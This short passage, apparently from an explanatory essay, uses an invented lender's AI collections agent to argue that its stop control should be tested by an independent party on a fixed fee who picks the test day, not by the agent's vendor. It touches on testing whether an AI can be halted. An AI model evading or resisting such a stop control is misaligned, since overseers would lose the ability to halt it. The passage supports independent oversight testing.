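
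The invented lender would have a smaller version of this problem if it hired the vendor of its collections agent to test the stop control. It should instead pay someone else a fixed fee to run the test and let that person choose the Saturday.
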